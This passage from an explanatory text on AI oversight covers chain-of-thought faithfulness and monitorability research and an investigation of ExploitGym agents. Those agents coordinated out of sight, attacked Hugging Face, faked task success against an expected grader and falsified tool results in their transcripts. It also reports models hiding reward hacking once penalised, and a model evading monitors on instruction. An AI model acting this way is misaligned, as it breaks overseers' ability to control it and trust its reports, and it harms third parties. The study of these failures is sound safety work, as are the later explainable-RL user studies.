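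One approach is to alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers working with Claude models cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then let the model continue to an answer. If someone changes "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 54" and the final answer stays correct, the model can't have depended on that line. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single faithfulness score for a model means little.

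In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and compared the models' answers with and without it. For example, if 60 of 200 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 18 of those 60, the model has disclosed the hint in 30% of the cases where it apparently mattered. The models in the study often used a hint without mentioning it. They also rarely mentioned the flaw they were exploiting when trained in environments that allowed reward hacking, the case that most concerns a supervisor.

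Hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems without them. One sign is that a model answers yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, and argues on different grounds each time. Someone who saw only one of the arguments might find it sound. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* describes a comparison in which three such models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but the test used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

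These results are less damaging to supervision than they seem. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it has no need to write about it. Sabotaging a large program over several hours is more likely to require written reasoning than picking option B. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can be highly informative even when it fails such tests. The tests do show, however, that a model's failure to mention an influence is poor evidence that the influence was absent.

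The answer a model shows users can also differ from its internal reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this divergence in openly available models, and *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer. Anyone investigating a model's behaviour therefore needs its raw reasoning as well as its answer.

Monitorability avoids part of the measurement problem because a researcher can check it against behaviour. If a model writes "the tests are easy to fool, so skip the real fix" and then passes the tests without fixing the problem, the text was useful to a monitor, whether or not it accurately describes the network's computation. *Lie to Me* notes that reasoning can also look faithful but be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

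*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two proxies for monitorability that any capable language model can score from a prompt. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A correct proof in an invented shorthand would score well on coverage but badly on legibility, while the sentence "the answer is 42" would be legible but score badly on coverage. A developer could use these scores to detect reasoning that had drifted into private notation or shrunk to nothing, but not to detect a complete, readable argument that had no influence on the answer.

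### What happens when developers train the reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker language model to monitor for reward hacking. The monitored models had learned during reinforcement learning to pass programming tests without solving the tasks. The monitor caught far more of these cases when it could read the models' reasoning than when it saw only their actions, because the models often wrote down what they were about to do.

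It is tempting to use such a monitor in training and penalise any reasoning it flags. If $R$ is the reward for the task, $m(z)$ is 1 when the monitor flags the reasoning $z$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, the new reward is

$$R' = R - \lambda\, m(z)$$

Suppose that an honest attempt passes 60% of the time, a hack always passes, and $\lambda = 0.8$. The honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, a hack that the model writes about in its reasoning earns 0.2, and a hack that the reasoning doesn't mention earns 1. The penalty therefore discourages hacks that the model writes about, but once the model happens to produce an unmentioned one, the learning rule strengthens it.

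Baker and colleagues found that a penalty on the reasoning brought some improvement at first, but with more training the models kept hacking the reward and stopped revealing it in the text. The developer then has the original problem and a monitor that no longer detects it. Baker and colleagues recommend accepting some bad-looking reasoning, and some loss of performance if necessary, to keep the text informative. The same argument applies to any detector used as a reward, because training favours whatever behaviour the detector misses.

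### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. This matters because OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use, both inside the company and for customers.

OpenAI's evaluations compare monitors that see different parts of the record. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the descriptions from the model's system card, the document that reports its tests:

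| Monitor | What it reads | What its recall measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Inputs and chain of thought | How much the reasoning reveals |
| Actions only | Inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results | How transparent the actions are |
| Full context | All of these | Overall monitorability |

Recall is the share of actual misbehaviour that a monitor flags:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{misbehaving runs that the monitor flags}}{\text{all misbehaving runs}}$$

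OpenAI uses full-context monitors in production. Even with this kind of monitor, the system card reports significantly lower monitorability for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A longer text gives a monitor more to find, and *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that Astra also reasons in fewer tokens, so comparing the two models at equal length leaves out part of the loss. In some tests, however, monitorability remained almost perfect.

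When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could sometimes evade its monitors, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but Astra's lower monitorability means that the count alone can't establish that it behaves better. If each model misbehaved in 100 runs, and the monitor's recall was 90% for Sol and 45% for Astra, the flags would fall from 90 to 45 with no change in behaviour. The actual drop in recall may have been much smaller than this, because OpenAI's monitor also sees actions, which are harder to leave out of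 the record than thoughts.

A similar caution applies to the measure of "verbalized metagaming" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which counts cases where a model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised that part of the card to emphasise that the measure covers only what the model writes. For a model that writes less about such things, the count is a lower bound on how often it considers them.

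OpenAI measures controllability separately, by testing how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it from a supervisor either. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

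People disagree about what caused the drop in monitorability. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper, gave OpenAI's view that it comes from a jump in intelligence, not from training the reasoning directly or changing the architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains a large part of the drop but argues that the drop is too big for capability to explain all of it. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning makes chains of thought less controllable, but Astra's became more controllable during training. If some detail of the training caused the drop, OpenAI might be able to reverse it, and the company says it is trying to. If greater capability is enough to cause it, each stronger model will probably be harder to monitor. OpenAI expects that a few more declines like this would soon make it much less confident in its current monitors.

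The UK AI Security Institute estimated how difficult a maths problem Astra can solve without any chain of thought, measuring difficulty by the time a person would need. *Astra is hard to monitor* interprets the result as about 30 minutes, where its author would have expected five to nine from the model's general ability. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure, and it had too little time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent. If the estimate is roughly right, it weakens the better of the two reasons for trusting the text, because the model can do more tasks without writing anything down.

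### Reasoning that never becomes text

Architecture can weaken that reason too. An ordinary language model passes information through its stack of layers once for each token. A looped Transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes it through some of the layers several times before producing the token. This extra computation produces no text. The Sokoban agent similarly updated its memory three times before every move.

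Astra uses a small amount of this. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI considers the effect on monitorability minimal. But the safety experts who spoke to Fortune for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) feared that OpenAI's decision would normalise the technique, and that other companies would extend it until no one could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Both men had signed the 2025 paper.

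They worry about incentives more than engineering. If silent reasoning is cheaper, a developer that keeps its model's reasoning in words bears all of the extra cost, and everyone else gets no benefit unless its competitors do the same.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods.

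They relied mainly on a copy of the agents' message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of transcripts mattered a great deal. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much these covered, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI put the coverage of the attack at roughly 30%. OpenAI then ran a much simpler search, for any transcript that referred to the board, which produced 1,196. The investigators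 repeated the test with the combined set on 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had written them and nearly all the others to a likely author.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that their agents account for well over 95% of the activity on the board. One failure in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true gap of up to about 5%, so "about 95% or more" would be safer. This is still far better evidence of coverage than most summaries of agents include. The original selection could only return more of what the searchers already expected to matter, which is the same flaw as choosing clips by an agent's own Q-values.

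### What the records showed about motive

An obvious guess was that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. To test it, the investigators took the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack and had a language model label every reason each agent's reasoning gave for joining:

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the tasks, or access to it | 97 |
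| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly every agent had both of the top two reasons, so this table can't separate them. The language model also picked a main reason for each agent, choosing the scoring program for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer, but they say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to inspect the labels in detail. The sample also leaves out the agents that started the attack, since it covers only agents that joined during one hour.

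The wider record supports the conclusion better than this count does. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and many agents had already worked that out, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them. Before the attack, most of the messages on the board were about ways to make a false success look genuine. The agents' reasoning shows that they did this because they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that a second program would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI ran no such check, but an investigator could hardly have discovered from the actions alone that hundreds of agents were trying to get around one.

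The agents' reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. The investigators also found little reasoning about deceiving people, but the experiments with hints show that the absence of such reasoning is weak evidence that the agents had no intent to deceive.

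Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so their account of the agents' motives rests on what the agents wrote. Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's activations to test whether it acted on its plan. The equivalent test for Wijk and colleagues' agents would be to tell one that nobody checks the transcripts and see whether it still joins the attack.

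The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full inquiry should cover, including whether specific reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

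### Records that agents had altered

A transcript's reliability depends on the system that records it. Many agents expected a program to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to change them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contain tool results that an agent had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler cases.

The investigators also searched for agents that reasoned about manipulating their chain of thought to fool the scorer, and found no evidence of it. The agents tampered with the part of the record they expected someone to grade but left their reasoning alone, which is odd, since anyone checking a full transcript could read the reasoning too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so nothing in training had taught the agents that a scorer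 would judge their reasoning. They also mention other possibilities, such as what the agents had read about ExploitGym. If the explanation about training is right, it is practical support for the advice of Baker and colleagues.

### Searching transcripts with language models

Nobody could read more than a thousand transcripts of this length in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Each of their twelve searches of the full set worked as follows:

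1. A language model reads every transcript in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents at a cost to its own task.
2. For each relevant entry, it writes an explanation and gives a score from 1 to 5 for importance.
3. An analysis agent reads the highest-scoring entries and a random sample of the others, and goes back to the transcripts to follow them up.
4. The agent writes a report, and people check selected passages against the original text.

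The score in the second step serves the same purpose as state importance for game agents, and it has a similar weakness, because people never see an important entry if the model scores it too low. An early search for deception missed all the falsified tool results. After the investigators found some by other means, they wrote a search for tampering, which still missed a case they already knew about.

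The definition of the behaviour can also change the result. A narrow search found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, while looser criteria that included some other ways of interfering with the scorer gave about 50%. Both numbers are valid, but quoting either without its definition could badly mislead people.

The analysis agents also made more obvious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the main findings. Wijk and colleagues were more concerned that the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

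GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to report on copies of itself. They noticed no lies in its analysis but say they might have missed some. They are less confident in their account than they would be for an incident small enough to read by hand. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check, at least on the conclusions about motive.

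Readers outside OpenAI can verify even less, because the company allowed the investigators to publish only thirty raw passages of reasoning, and the rest of their examples are paraphrases. The messages are dense with abbreviations and often make sense only with a lot of context. Their legibility, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* treats as a property to track, was already poor.

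### Representations that a model could put into words

If more reasoning moves out of the text, supervisors will need to look for it in the activations. OpenAI draws this conclusion from its own results and calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that the company has no promising substitute ready.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, studies representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so. These verbalisable representations lie between the text and the rest of the network's activity. The idea comes from neuroscience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people have no access to most of what their brains do, such as the adjustments that keep them upright, but can describe, control and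 deliberately reason with a small part of it. Gurnee and colleagues report a comparable division in language models between verbalisable representations and the rest.

Their method is the Jacobian lens. In this field, a lens is a technique for translating activations into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives,

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_j}$$

in which each entry gives the rate at which one output $y_i$ changes with one activation $h_j$. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the score of the word "test" by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. Derivatives like these connect what is happening inside the network to words it might produce, including words that never appear in its answer.

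Such a lens could be useful to a supervisor because it might show a consideration that the chain of thought omits. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, for example, it might reveal that the model was representing the expert's hint while its chain of thought covered only the question. A probe could reveal this too, but only if someone had thought to train one for hints.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired the work. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face's website, concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. As with the Sokoban probes, supervision depends on whether changing the representations changes what the model does, not on whether the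 model has experiences.

Even a reliable lens of this kind would miss whatever the network can't put into words, which is most of its activity if the analogy with the brain holds. Earlier tools for reading activations also give reason for caution, because they helped mainly with the easiest models in the audits of planted behaviours. Training a model to keep unwelcome words out of the lens's output would carry the same risk as penalising its written reasoning.

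## Do explanations help the people who supervise an agent?

Researchers can check a surrogate's fidelity or a probe's accuracy without involving anyone who has to supervise the agent, and many stop there. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. The studies that do involve people measure different things, and an explanation that helps with one task can be useless for another.

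### What a study can measure

The warehouse manager could use an explanation in several ways, each of which suggests a different test:

| What the study measures | A question for the manager | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Which way will the robot turn here? | People can guess right without understanding the robot |
| Choosing the better agent | Which of these two robots should deliver the parcels? | Both robots may be bad |
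| Finding a fault | What made the robot slip on Tuesday? | Researchers need to know the true cause |
| Correcting a fault | What would you change, and did the change work? | Researchers need an agent that people can change |
| Trusting to the right degree | Which of the robot's decisions would you overrule? | The test has to include bad decisions |
| Feeling satisfied | How helpful was the explanation? | No answer is wrong |

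Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on opinions such as those in the last row. They want studies to measure "actionability", meaning whether an explanation can change what people do. A misleading explanation can do that too, so the measure is only useful if the task has a right answer. Most of the tests they propose have one. For instance, researchers can train several agents with different reward functions and ask people which goal a given agent is pursuing.

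The choice of test also limits which explanations researchers can compare. If participants must predict the agent's next action, an explanation that states the action would give away the answer. A counterfactual would do the same if participants had to say what change to the scene would alter the action. Asking about the agent's next sub-goal avoids both problems, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers might have to label the sub-goals by hand. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, because people may do well by guessing.

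Fault-finding is the task closest to what a supervisor does after an accident. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 participants had to recognise what had caused an agent's failures. It treats satisfaction, trust and mental effort as separate outcomes, so a gain in one can't be mistaken for a gain in another.

Trust is harder to measure because more of it isn't always better. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tests whether trust is appropriate by asking people which of two Pacman agents they would want to play for them. Their choice shows which agent they trust more, but not whether they should rely on either.

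Suppose the warehouse robot makes 100 decisions, 80 good and 20 bad. Without an explanation, the manager accepts 70 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones, and so judges 80 correctly. With an explanation, the manager accepts 78 good and 18 bad ones. Acceptance rises from 80 to 96, which looks like a success, but the manager still judges only 80 decisions correctly and now accepts 8 more bad ones.

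### Confidence, satisfaction and accuracy

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They recruited 100 people online, showed them a game state with one explanation, and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would give 25%. The ratings run from 1 to 5:

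| Explanation | Correct answers | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly about half as often with the sentence. A sentence such as "Pacman will move left" is clear, but an agent with any of the four goals might move left. People don't know the right answer, so they can't easily judge whether an explanation left out what they needed, though they can rate how easy it was to follow.

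People's confidence was also an unreliable guide to their accuracy. When they were very confident after seeing the sentence, they were right in only 20.8% of cases. With the video, however, accuracy generally rose with confidence, reaching 60.3% among very confident answers.

The reward chart had the lowest ratings and the second-highest accuracy, but its average accuracy is misleading. People were right 50.5% of the time when identifying the agent that tried to lose a life, probably because only that agent expected negative rewards. Their accuracy averaged about 30% for the other three goals.

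The saliency maps came from the method that Puri and colleagues had tested on chess players, who solved more puzzles with the maps than without. Here, people using the maps identified the agent's goal no better than chance, and for every goal the most popular answer was wrong. The two results are compatible, since a chess player looking for one good move can use a map of the pieces that matter to that move, whereas a person trying to identify the goal of a whole game has to guess why the highlighted features matter. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network may associate different features with the same goal.

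The study also has weaknesses. It used only four questions per method, some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and the agents sometimes played badly given their goals. The video was the only explanation that showed the agent playing, so it may have succeeded because people learned more from seeing what the agent did than from any account of why.

Gyevnar and Towers point out that ratings can still indicate whether people will adopt an explanation, and that comparing people's confidence with their accuracy shows who holds strong false beliefs about an agent. A misleading explanation is worse if it is popular, because more people will use it.

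### Saliency maps and reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 students with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack an object in one of four areas, and the students predicted which object it would attack before seeing what it did. One group saw saliency maps, a second saw bars showing the parts of each action's expected reward, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, the students described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of concepts.

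Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The two kinds of explanation also drew attention to different things. Two-thirds of the people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps. All eight people who noticed a fault in its value estimates had seen reward bars.

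The fault was that the agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units even when it attacked an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked at random and hit its own side, and its estimates still included those accidents after the random attacks had stopped. Its choices looked sensible, so nobody could have found the fault by watching it play. About one in eight of the people who saw the bars mentioned it, which is a low rate if the aim is to catch faults.

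The prediction results were quite different. No group got better at predicting over the 14 decisions. At three of them, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these, people with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen. The students had eight minutes for each decision after the first. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

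Anderson and colleagues would have reached one conclusion about showing both explanations from the descriptions alone and the opposite conclusion from those three decisions alone. At other decisions, the combination seemed to help. Everyone who saw only reward bars mispredicted one of these decisions, because the agent's own health was decisive and the bars did not show how much it mattered. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain.

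An earlier study of a Pacman agent, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), also found little benefit for prediction. Saliency maps helped people no more than plain screenshots did, though the results varied a lot between scenes.

### Adding explanations to a summary

A HIGHLIGHTS summary shows what an agent does in important states, and a local explanation might show why. Huber and colleagues tested this combination in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* by laying saliency maps over the summary clips. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports that the maps did little to help people understand the agent. The maps marked what the agent responded to, but viewers struggled to work out how that affected its choices, and the moving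 video made the maps harder to read.

Septon and colleagues therefore replaced the maps with reward bars and the clips with still images. They tested the combination with 127 people on a driving task and 159 on Pacman. Each participant saw states that HIGHLIGHTS had selected or states drawn at random from recordings, either as videos without reward bars or as still images with them. Participants then compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, and judged which the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

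Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both tasks. Without bars, the HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips in Pacman but not in driving. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped where an agent's preferences were close. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The success rates for that agent were:

| States shown | Without reward bars | With reward bars |
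|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| Chosen by HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

People who saw only videos did worse than random guessing among the three answers, which would give about 33%. The 11-point difference between the two groups with bars is suggestive at best, because their confidence intervals overlap widely.

These results favour reward bars, but the test gave them an advantage because it asked which reward mattered more to the agent, and the bars show the expected amount of each reward. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. In Pacman, the researchers decided what each agent preferred from its actions and Q-values, so the bars displayed part of the evidence used to set the correct answers. Asking what the agent would do at an unfamiliar junction would have been a harder test.

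The bars improved accuracy over the videos without making people more confident or satisfied, so a study that relied on ratings would again have missed the main result.

Local explanations aren't always more helpful than global ones. *xSRL* (2024) reports that, for safe and unsafe agents in a navigation task, people answered more accurately with a global explanation than with a local one. This makes sense if the question was about safety, which depends on everything the agent does.

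### Judging whether an update helped

A supervisor who corrects an agent also needs to know whether the correction worked. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. Blue and green balls earned points, while red balls, lava and each step cost points. The analysis covered 280 people recruited online, who went through five rounds:

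1. They watched the agent play on one board.
2. They marked actions they disagreed with and gave the actions they preferred.
3. The system looked through a set of policies trained in advance and picked the one that best matched all their corrections so far.
4. The system showed them the old and new policies side by side.
5. They accepted or rejected the new policy.

The groups differed in the fourth step. One group saw both policies on the board its members had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group received only a notice of the update and had to accept it.

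Accepting every update would have been a poor strategy. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the corrected board, but only 65% improved it across a fixed set of 18 boards. A correction can fix the situation the supervisor was looking at and make the agent perform worse in others.

The group that saw the corrected board was best at judging changes on that board. The group that saw the largest difference was best at judging whether the agent had improved across all 18 boards, and its advantage was greatest when an update had made the agent worse overall. It chose correctly in 72.7% of those cases, compared with 42.0% for the corrected-board group, who usually kept the worse agent after watching their own correction succeed.

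At the end, participants chose whether to play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play for them. Among people who had seen the largest differences, those who handed over control had better agents than those who didn't, as we would expect if they judged well when to trust the agent. This was not true of the other groups. There is weaker evidence that people who had seen the largest differences handed over control more often, because they differed significantly only from the random-board group.

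Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three kinds of demonstration. People who saw the corrected board a second time gave higher ratings to one statement, that the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. The demonstrations did help them see this, but seeing the change was not enough for them to tell whether to keep the new policy.

The successful method needs the true reward function to find the board with the largest difference in score. A system that had this function could calculate which policy was better and reject bad updates without asking anyone. In real use, though, usually nobody has written down the person's preferences. A developer could instead look for the largest difference in behaviour, as Amitai and Amir did for pairs of agents, but Solomon and colleagues did not test that.

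Showing the largest difference can also mislead the manager about whether an update helped. Suppose an update to the warehouse robot lowers its score by 1 in each of 17 layouts and raises it by 10 in the eighteenth. The robot's total score falls by 7, but the demonstration would show the one layout where it improved. Showing the corrected layout, the largest difference and a few random cases would give the manager a better chance of noticing the overall decline.

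### Putting feature scores into sentences

Many explanations are hard to use because they consist of numbers or coloured patches. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn such explanations into plain language in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. They ran agents in the pole-balancing and spacecraft-landing tasks and calculated how much each input feature influenced an action. They then gave a language model the state, the action, the feature scores and a description of the task, and asked it why the agent had acted as it did.

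People graded the resulting texts for soundness (logical consistency) and fidelity (here, agreement with the feature scores). If the warehouse robot's scores were 0.7 for the spill and 0.1 for the parcel's weight, a text that named the spill as the main reason would be faithful. It would be unsound if it added that the spill made the long route shorter.

Simply asking the model to reason step by step often produced errors. Belouadah and colleagues tried two improvements. In the first, one language model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its explanation, another scored each version, and the system kept the best. For larger models, this raised soundness by 23% and fidelity by 17% on average. The second, training the models on good explanations, worked better for smaller models, raising soundness by 58% and fidelity by 52%.

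The researchers also had a language model grade the texts. Its grades agreed well with people's, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Using the model makes comparing thousands of explanations much less work.

But both are grades of the text and don't show whether a reader can use it. A faithful text repeats any problems in the feature scores, including those Atrey and colleagues found with saliency maps. The rewriting method also rewarded fluent language, which makes an explanation easier to read but could also make a wrong one more convincing.

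*Understanding Your Agent* (2023), an earlier study of explanations by language models, asked readers which of two explanations they found more helpful. Readers could see what the agent did next, so they could take accuracy into account. This is better than asking for a first impression, but a supervisor has to decide before seeing what the agent does next.

### Operators of power grids, cooling systems and networks

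People who run real control systems have more at stake than Pacman players, and often less time. AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI that assists the operators of power grids, railways and air traffic. In a grid control room, for example, an agent might recommend a switching action to relieve an overloaded line. The operator would see the network loads and the alarm alongside this recommendation, and would have to accept it, reject it or find an alternative.

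Suppose the operator has ten minutes before the line has to be disconnected and needs six of them to simulate the recommended action. That leaves four minutes to read an explanation, half the time Anderson and colleagues allowed their students for each decision in a simple game. A picture of the predicted loads after the switch might then be more useful than a full account of the agent's reasons.

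Bad recommendations would also be rarer than in the experiments, so a test for operators has to count bad recommendations accepted and good ones rejected separately. If 98 of every 100 recommendations are good, an operator who accepts all of them is right 98% of the time. With an explanation, the operator might catch both bad ones but also reject five good ones, and so be right only 95% of the time. The explanation would still be well worth having if a needless rejection costs a little money and a bad switch could cause a blackout.

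An operator supervising data-centre cooling may have no single decision to approve. If the system made 300 small adjustments in ten minutes, the operator would have two seconds for each, too little for separate explanations to be of use. The operator could review summaries afterwards, or engineers could set limits in advance. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of switching the system off and alerting a person when a reading passes a threshold. An explanation would then be most useful after the alarm, when the operator has to find out what went wrong.

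Whittlestone and colleagues question whether such limits are enough oversight. They also point out that some systems may keep learning after deployment, possibly faster than people can follow. The operator would then face the same problem as the people in the gridworld study, but without knowing exactly when the policy changed, and perhaps without an old policy to compare with the new one.

In network slicing, which divides one mobile network into several virtual ones, an agent faces a similar problem of scale because it has to share capacity between many slices as traffic changes. *Towards transparent 6G AI-RAN* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that explain such agents or let people steer them, and the testbeds used to evaluate those methods. It lists scaling up and coping with different traffic patterns among the open problems. A testbed can show that an explanation method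 runs under realistic traffic, but researchers would need to test the method with operators to find out whether it improves their decisions.

All the user studies above used games or simple simulated tasks, and most recruited members of the public or students. Solomon and colleagues warn that their results may differ for professionals. Grid operators know how their network normally behaves, so they might spot a strange recommendation that a novice would accept, and might need less explanation to do so. But their expectations could also mislead them when an agent relies on something they wouldn't consider, much as people misread the saliency maps in Ms. Pacman. Operators would also use the same explanations for months, long enough to learn their weaknesses or to stop reading them. Anderson and colleagues saw no improvement in prediction over 14 decisions, but their study used a single two-hour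 session.

The studies of novices are still useful for deciding what to test. Researchers could have working operators handle realistic faults in a simulator, with their usual time limits and a few deliberately bad recommendations. Half the operators would see only the recommendations, and half would also see explanations. The researchers would count how many bad recommendations each group stopped and how many good ones it rejected.

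## Written reports on trained agents

A saliency map, a surrogate tree or a user study describes one version of an agent at one point in time. Someone deciding whether to keep using the agent also needs to know what its training rewarded, what people have seen it do, how they checked their explanations, and what would make the findings outdated.

These facts depend on one another. The CoinRun agent had a correct reward function, so a reader who knew only the reward function would have expected the agent to fetch the coin. To predict that it might not, the reader would also have needed to know that the coin lay at the far right in every training level. A fidelity of 97.9% means little unless the report lists the states the researchers tested, and the figure no longer holds once engineers retrain the network.

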